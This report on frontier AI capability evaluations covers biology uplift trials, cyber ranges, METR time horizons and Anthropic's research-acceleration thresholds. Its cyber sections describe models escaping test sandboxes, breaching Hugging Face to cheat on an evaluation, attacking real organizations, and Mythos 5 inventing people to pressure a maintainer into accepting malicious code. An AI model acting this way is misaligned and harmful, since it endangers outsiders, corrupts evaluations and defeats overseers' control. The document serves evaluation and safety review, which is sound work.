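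That 41% may overstate the others' chances, since the people who chose correctly were perhaps more able to start with. Still, the finding weakens the idea that a lack of manual skill protects us whatever the models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, and suggest that future trials could find more uplift. SecureBio's own tests of newer models point the same way, but a better answer on a transcript does not show how many more people would finish the work.

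The forecasters expected less from better models. After learning the first result, they gave a median prediction of 7% success with models if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling such gaps with a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would need results from many uplift studies to build one, but they have only a few good ones. Benchmarks alone would have predicted a much larger effect in the Active Site trial than the team found.

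METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers another way to keep up, though it concerns AI research rather than biology. Every participant used a model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

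For a release decision, it is sensible to compare a new model with an older one if attackers can already use the older one. But small gains accumulate. If three successive models each raised success 1.5-fold over the one before, together they would raise it about 3.4-fold, yet a study of each release might find no significant difference. Some studies therefore still need a group that has no AI.

The last objection is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a sick cell culture is an obvious thing to show a model. Their confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, models often did better alone than when novices used them.

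Hong and colleagues found that participants who used models more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't settle whether heavier use helps, because people may turn to a chatbot most when their work is going badly. Participants' poor use of the models is also partly realistic, since many real novices would be just as clumsy. But a determined attacker could practice for months, so the trial is a better guide to the average beginner than to the most capable one.

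Other features of the trial probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed. They attempted the tasks separately and never had to use the result of one in the next, and the DNA task was simpler than the real one. On the other hand, they could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. These features affected both groups, so they matter more for estimating how often people would succeed than for estimating how much a model would help.

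### Turning a null result into a claim

A developer needs more than a non-significant difference to cite a trial as evidence of safety. A trial with two people in each group would almost never find a significant difference, even with a very dangerous model. Vaccaro and colleagues ask instead for an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance how much uplift they could accept and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

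The 95% interval for the core tasks can serve as a rough version of that test. Its upper end is 2.62, so the data rule out a threefold rise but not a doubling. Whether a doubling would be dangerous depends on the threshold. Once the results came out in February 2026, a developer could therefore have said that the leading models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chance of completing these tasks. It could not have said that they gave no uplift, and it certainly cannot say so about the models of December 2026.

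Before the trial, informed people could reasonably believe that a quarter of beginners would complete this work with a model's help. The trial made that belief unreasonable for the models of mid-2025, so it was worth running even though it was too small to determine the models' effect. If Active Site had rejected it in advance for lack of statistical power, experts would still be arguing from benchmarks and intuition.

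Researchers could also run a longer trial instead of recruiting 500 people. If the extra time allowed 20% of the internet group to succeed, about 64 people per group, fewer than Active Site had, would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues recommend longer trials or larger pilot studies, so that the next team can choose tasks that beginners sometimes complete.

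## Check whether cyber tests stand for real attacks

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real harm than biology tests can, because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, while biology evaluators cannot let anyone make a real pathogen. But the most realistic cyber tests usually leave out a defender who notices the attack and responds. In 2026, models also attacked real organizations during tests, which gave evaluators a reason to limit testing that is unrelated to validity.

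### From questions to simulated networks

In the simplest cyber tests, a model gives an answer or writes a single command. In NL2Bash, for example, it translates a plain-English instruction into a computer command. A model that fails lacks basic knowledge, but passing is very little evidence that it could carry out a real attack, where nobody spells out each command in advance.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are harder, but each one is self-contained and has a solution, so the model can rely on there being something to find. AISI first adapted public puzzles, then built its own simulated networks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

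Other tests use flaws in real software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means using it to make the program do something it shouldn't. Most of these benchmarks test only the second skill. CyberGym, for instance, has 1,507 flaws that people had already found. The model receives a description of each one and has to make the program crash. ExploitBench goes beyond crashes and measures how much control the model gains over part of a web browser, but it also gives the model a description of the flaw first.

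The most realistic common test is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. It tests whether a model can combine many skills over a long attack, though the model starts with access to the network and doesn't have to break in.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, lists other ways in which the institute's ranges are easier than real targets. They have no active defenders or common defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. According to AISI's paper on the ranges, the institute recorded the alerts but did not count them in the score. The ranges also have fewer machines and files than a typical company network, so a model has less irrelevant material to search through.

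The missing defenders could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who can do every step perfectly would finish 0.95³², or about 19%, of the time. If the risk were 1% per step, the attacker would finish about 72% of the time. Nobody knows the right figure for current models, so evaluators cannot convert a success on an undefended range into a success rate against a defended company.

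A failure on an undefended range is more informative than a success, because adding defenders would only make the attack harder. If evaluators tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, its failure is evidence that it could not carry out a similar attack on a better-defended network. As with the virology tests, evaluators lose this evidence once models start to succeed.

### How quickly models outgrew the tests

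In early 2024, the best models could barely complete AISI's beginner-level cyber tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

By May, AISI had nearly run out of hard puzzles. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite with only six puzzles that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens.

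AISI keeps that limit low because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate the models' time horizons. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting figures understate what the models can do. A developer could therefore use the figures to describe a trend, but not to claim that a model lacks an ability.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than both estimates predicted. At the February rate, doubling the length of a test's longest task gives its designer less than five extra months before models catch up.

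Some companies gave up on the public benchmarks even earlier. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered the benchmarks useless. Armadin sells its own AI-based security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but AISI's results also support it.

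Evaluators have turned to tests in which the model must complete a whole attack. One of these, CyScenarioBench from the testing company Irregular, gives credit only for complete runs. The table combines AISI's results with figures from developers' reports, collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

| Test | Results |
|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | Mythos Preview 73% |
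| SCONE-Bench, from Anthropic: flaws in financial programs on a blockchain | Mythos Preview 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, from Irregular | Gemini 3 Pro 0%; Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%; Mythos Preview 29.2%; Mythos 5 36.7% |
| The Last Ones, from AISI | GPT-5.5 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos Preview 3 of 10; newer version of Mythos Preview 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, from AISI: a network with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview none; newer version 3 of 10 |

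CyScenarioBench can still distinguish between models. The ranges are less precise because ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes in ten attempts each would arise by chance about 37% of the time.

A model's failure on a cyber range may show little about what it can do. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, AISI warned that this did not mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range. A developer that had cited the April failure as evidence of safety would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks. A reviewer should always check that the tested version is the one the developer will release.

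Undefended ranges will probably saturate too. AISI expects that the strongest models will soon do too well on them to be told apart, and it is building ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks. In late June 2026, Irregular released another benchmark, which tests whether models can carry out specific parts of an attack, such as reaching a restricted network.

### What the tests showed about Mythos Preview

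AISI concluded from its ranges that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Anthropic's own evidence came partly from real software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. With evidence like this, nobody has to show that a practice task resembles a real one, because this is the software that real attackers would target.

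Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months earlier, so no capability threshold in that policy required the decision, but the tests still mattered.

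Skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and considered exploiting flaws separately from finding them.

It combined about 15 benchmarks on exploiting flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several benchmarks were too close to saturation to show a difference. Newer and harder benchmarks did show one, which corrected the skeptics who had been misled by the saturated ones.

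Epoch AI could not reach a clear answer on finding software flaws because every benchmark for that skill was saturated, so it looked at real software instead. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

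Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It could equally mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a far better model would have found little. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

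Someone could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment that gives Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget and has people check every flaw they report. Until then, Anthropic's claim of a leap is well supported for exploiting flaws but only partly supported for finding them. The decision to restrict the model doesn't depend on the claim about finding flaws, because an attacker can exploit flaws that others have found. Epoch AI expected that wide access would have forced organizations to patch their software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

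### What happened outside the tests

Accidents soon provided some evidence about real targets. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that by late August, models from at least three companies had reached the open internet and breached real victims' systems.

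The skills that models show in tests therefore carry over to at least some real companies. We can't infer from the accidents how often a model would succeed, because we hear about breaches but rarely about failed attempts.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

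Part of this was predictable from the tests. AISI's April results suggested that weakly defended organizations would be the first at risk. AISI also found that a leading open model, one that anyone can download, trailed the best models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests. If that gap held, open models of similar ability to Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would have arrived between August and November, which fits the timing of the rise.

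The tests match the real attacks less closely than they appear to. Attackers may have used models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the number of attacks depends on how many criminals take up the tools, which no test of a model measures. AISI had written in May that it could not tell from its evidence how these abilities would carry over to defended systems. The tests gave useful warning of which targets were vulnerable and roughly when, but not of the scale of the attacks. A developer that had stopped testing in spring because the ranges were unrealistic would have had less warning.

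### When a realistic test reaches real people

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs a model acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

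In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The ranges don't include alert humans who could stop an attack, as the maintainer did here.

To make the test more valid, AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as an attacker would, and had the developers' cyber safeguards turned off so that they would not hide a model's ability. It had also made mistakes. In some runs, errors in the instructions led the model to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered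 quickly enough as models improved.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It said it would resume them only after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring, and reviewing how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

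Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company judged the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

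Both organizations limited testing because it could hurt people, and neither argued that its tests measured the wrong thing. A reviewer should judge the safety reason on different evidence: what went wrong, what the organization will fix, and when it will resume testing. AISI's pause is a good model because AISI addressed all three. If a developer cites safety but sets no conditions for restarting, its pause may become permanent.

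### What isolation costs

Cutting the internet connection does not by itself make a test safe. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had been told it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and advises evaluators to practice emergency shutdowns.

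Isolation can also make the results less useful. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that evaluators must replicate the threat they are testing for as closely as possible, and that some models may need controlled access to the internet. Irregular sells this kind of testing, and its own errors had given models internet access during some evaluations, but his point is sound. A model that cannot download a tool or look something up may fail a task it could do with a connection. Isolation therefore makes a failure weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, without weakening the evidence from a success.

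The new safeguards can lower scores too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators will underestimate the model if they count these stopped runs as ordinary failures, so they should report them separately, as they should with refusals.

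Evaluators can recover much of the lost realism without the open internet. They can put copies of common tools inside the closed network, or allow connections only to approved sites. They can also test models on a real system they own. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, models looked for weaknesses in AISI's own cloud platform. Evaluators can also add defenders, the largest omission from the current ranges, without any outside connection.

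Simulated people can stand in for real ones in some tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise in a simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The simulation therefore reproduced the behavior from the original incident without putting anyone at risk. This result also gives evaluators a reason to take bad conduct in a simulation seriously even if the model seems to think that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 reasoned similarly when its targets were real people.

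A developer that moves its cyber tests offline can measure the effect by taking an older model it has already tested with internet access, running it again in the closed environment, and comparing the scores. If they are about the same, isolation has made little difference on those tasks, at least for that model. If the score falls sharply, the developer should not present a newer model's low offline score as evidence of safety until it has supplied whatever the closed environment was missing.

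## Check whether autonomy tests stand for real work

Autonomy evaluators worry most about AI research with few people involved. That research would take place inside AI companies, so a developer can watch for it directly as well as test for it with proxies. Anthropic now relies partly on such observation, and a reviewer has to judge whether it gives better evidence or only evidence that is harder to check.

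Autonomy evaluations are meant to show whether a model can finish long technical tasks alone and whether it can speed up AI research. Long tasks matter because a model that works for days without supervision has more chances to do damage that nobody notices. Anthropic's policy singles out AI research because faster progress there could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. A model can be good at long tasks without speeding up research much, for example if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

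### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure of work on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which AISI adapted for its hacking tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

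METR then gives a model six independent runs at each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model's fitted probability of success on a task is 1/(1 + t/4), where t is the number of hours the task takes a human. Doubling the task's length then halves the model's odds of success.

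| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because a few broken tasks would change them too much, but the example shows that a model with a "four-hour horizon" may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

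The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Models also don't have an even chance of solving every task at their horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

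### METR is running out of long tasks

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had been about 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4. The estimate more than doubled, but the intervals overlap so much that the horizons alone don't establish how far apart the two models are. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, attributes this uncertainty to a nearly saturated benchmark. It adds that the benchmark has few of the longest tasks, and that the times humans need for them are more often guessed.

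METR (2026) had tried to fix this in January by enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, the data don't clearly show the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so METR has to extrapolate the horizon. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

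Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR's latest update came out on November 20 and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks should help for a while, but timing several experts on a task that takes a month is expensive.

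The top of the interval matters most when a developer wants to rule out a capability. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could not have shown that the model couldn't do a 40-hour week's work, because the interval extended to 66 hours.

### What the number leaves out

METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, unlike most jobs. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. For example, a program can pass its tests even though no maintainer would accept it.

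The November update reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and that its staff rated none of the results as clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America points to how companies train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. Those choices are a large part of research, so a long horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence that a model could run a research program.

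The human times are uncertain too. METR's contractors are new to each task, and METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who does that work every day. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. If METR is right, a model's time horizon is longer than it would be if measured against experienced employees.

Other errors make models' time horizons look too short. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given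 its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested and could affect the trend as well.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At those limits, the 50% horizon of the model in the example would fall from four hours to 2.6, and its 80% horizon would rise from one hour to two. *How to game the METR plot* describes a case from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down. Headline figures like this one were based on only about 14 tasks.

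The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. It therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

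These critiques weaken different claims. Clean tasks exaggerate how useful a model would be in a real job, so a high score is weaker evidence of real autonomy. They do little harm to a rule-out claim, since a model that fails a tidy, well-explained task would probably also fail an untidy one of the same length. The shortage of long tasks does the most harm to rule-out claims, for the same reason that saturation did in biology.

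### Programmers who thought they were faster

A productivity trial measures how much a model speeds up people's real work. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 open-source programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They brought 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

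The programmers were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Benchmarks predicted the effect just as poorly, because the models of the time already did well on programming tests. METR's tasks are new to the people who attempt them, but these programmers knew their code very well and held it to high standards, so the tools could help them less.

The trial is weak evidence of how AI affects programming speed today, because it covered 16 people and used models that are now almost two years old. METR began a follow-up in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had lost confidence in the design because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do without it. In the follow-up, people from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to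 9% more. METR thought this estimate probably understated the benefit, since the missing tasks were likely to be the ones where AI helped most.

The lesson that self-reports can mislead has held up better than the 19% figure. Asking more people would not have corrected the error, because most of them were wrong in the same direction. An AI developer that relies on its employees' impressions has the same problem.

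### Anthropic asks its staff

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up the scaling of AI. As models improved, Anthropic's automated tests became less useful for ruling out that a model had reached the lower threshold. The company therefore also surveyed staff who used the models heavily, 18 for Opus 4.5 and 16 for Opus 4.6, and reported that none of them considered the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The Opus 4.6 group's estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

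In February 2026, Anthropic described these assessments as more subjective than it would like. But surveying staff does answer part of the critique of benchmarks, because the respondents had used the model for real research, with its vague goals and half-documented code, and because a survey doesn't saturate the way a test does.

But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which used the survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that such responses are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." That error probably made little difference, but someone reading only the published summary could not have found it.

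METR also objected that the argument overlooked a danger short of full automation. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher might still greatly speed up a whole laboratory. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6. Those evaluations were imperfect, but they supported a conclusion that the survey could not.

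It is hard to tell whether a staff survey overstates or understates what AI can do. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and if Anthropic's employees do the same, a low estimate from them is reassuring. But when asked whether AI could replace a researcher, employees may be reluctant to say that a machine could do a colleague's job, and they may know that a "yes" would oblige their company to do more. The trial doesn't show which way answers to that question are biased.

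### What counts as double the pace

The February 2026 rewrite replaced the two thresholds with one. A model reaches it if the model could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

The February wording referred to squeezing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified capabilities. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, two such years fit into one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

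The two readings differ much more than they seem to. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new algorithms. In that model, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labor.

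Suppose instead that AI only doubles researchers' productivity. Algorithms would then improve about 1.4 times as fast, but because half of overall progress comes from computing power, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic wrote that its clarification didn't significantly change the substance of the policy. The clarification may well reflect what the company had meant all along, but anyone who had read the threshold the other way would have expected it to be reached far sooner.

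By July, the definition had become stricter again. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration also has to seem likely, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. The second baseline is sensible if it prevents a false alarm after a slow year. But Anthropic tightened the definition while its own pace was increasing, so a reviewer should apply both versions to the same data and see whether the conclusion changes.

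### From opinions back to measurements

Anthropic's later system cards estimate how much faster progress has become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for Haiku. METR's staff also spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data. Their main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

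That figure comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. The index needs results from comparable tests over several generations of models. A developer that gave up benchmarks because no single score was convincing would therefore also lose the index, its best measure of the threshold.

The index has some of the same weaknesses as the tests it is made of. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so the index doesn't show that research judgment is improving as fast. Depending on how METR did the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (well past the threshold). It was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise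 continued at its old pace.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI would now be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7. On METR's central estimates, then, progress is twice as fast as it used to be but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's threshold in the July policy requires a doubling on both comparisons.

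Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These views differ partly because the estimates are uncertain and partly because the policy allows the same estimate to be interpreted in different ways.

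Anthropic staff's impressions now roughly agree with the measurements. Cotra estimates that keeping overall progress at double speed takes about a tenfold increase in what researchers can do, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. She reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold. This agreement provides some support, but her model and the survey responses could each easily be wrong by a factor of two.

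### Whether outsiders can check it

Observing real research answers the validity critique better than adding more tidy programming tasks, because the threshold concerns the company's own pace of research. However, outsiders can't repeat a year of research at Anthropic the way they can rerun a public benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be genuine, but readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

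A summary can also sound more certain than the estimate behind it. In August, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

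Staff judgment is therefore a useful addition to tests but a poor replacement for them. A reviewer who receives a staff survey should ask to see the exact questions, how the company chose the respondents, and every answer, including blanks. For an estimate of the pace of research, the reviewer should ask for the full range, the baseline, and the share the company attributes to AI. If the company has also stopped running benchmarks, nobody can calculate the pace next year, and the reviewer will have to rely on what the staff say.

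## Check where the threshold came from

The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its AI research threshold is partly about what the threshold means, and the meaning of biology thresholds is also unclear. Some critics of dangerous-capability evaluations conclude that developers set thresholds arbitrarily, so it means little which side a model falls on. To judge that complaint, a reviewer has to find out who chose the threshold and why. Knowing what kind of threshold it is also helps, because people use the word for several different things.

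### Harm, ability and score

A threshold can be a level of harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. A "capability threshold" is the ability that would enable the harm, such as being able to help a novice make a known pathogen. A threshold can also be a test score that a developer treats as a sign of that ability, such as the average score of human virologists. The score is better called a cut-off.

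Deciding how much harm is too much is a value judgment, and OpenAI has made it in two ways. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet both documents define the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons in the same words, so the number of deaths can differ by a factor of 40 or more without changing the ability OpenAI tests for. That may be sensible, since a model that helps with a small attack may well help with a large one, but OpenAI evidently didn't derive the threshold from the amount of harm.

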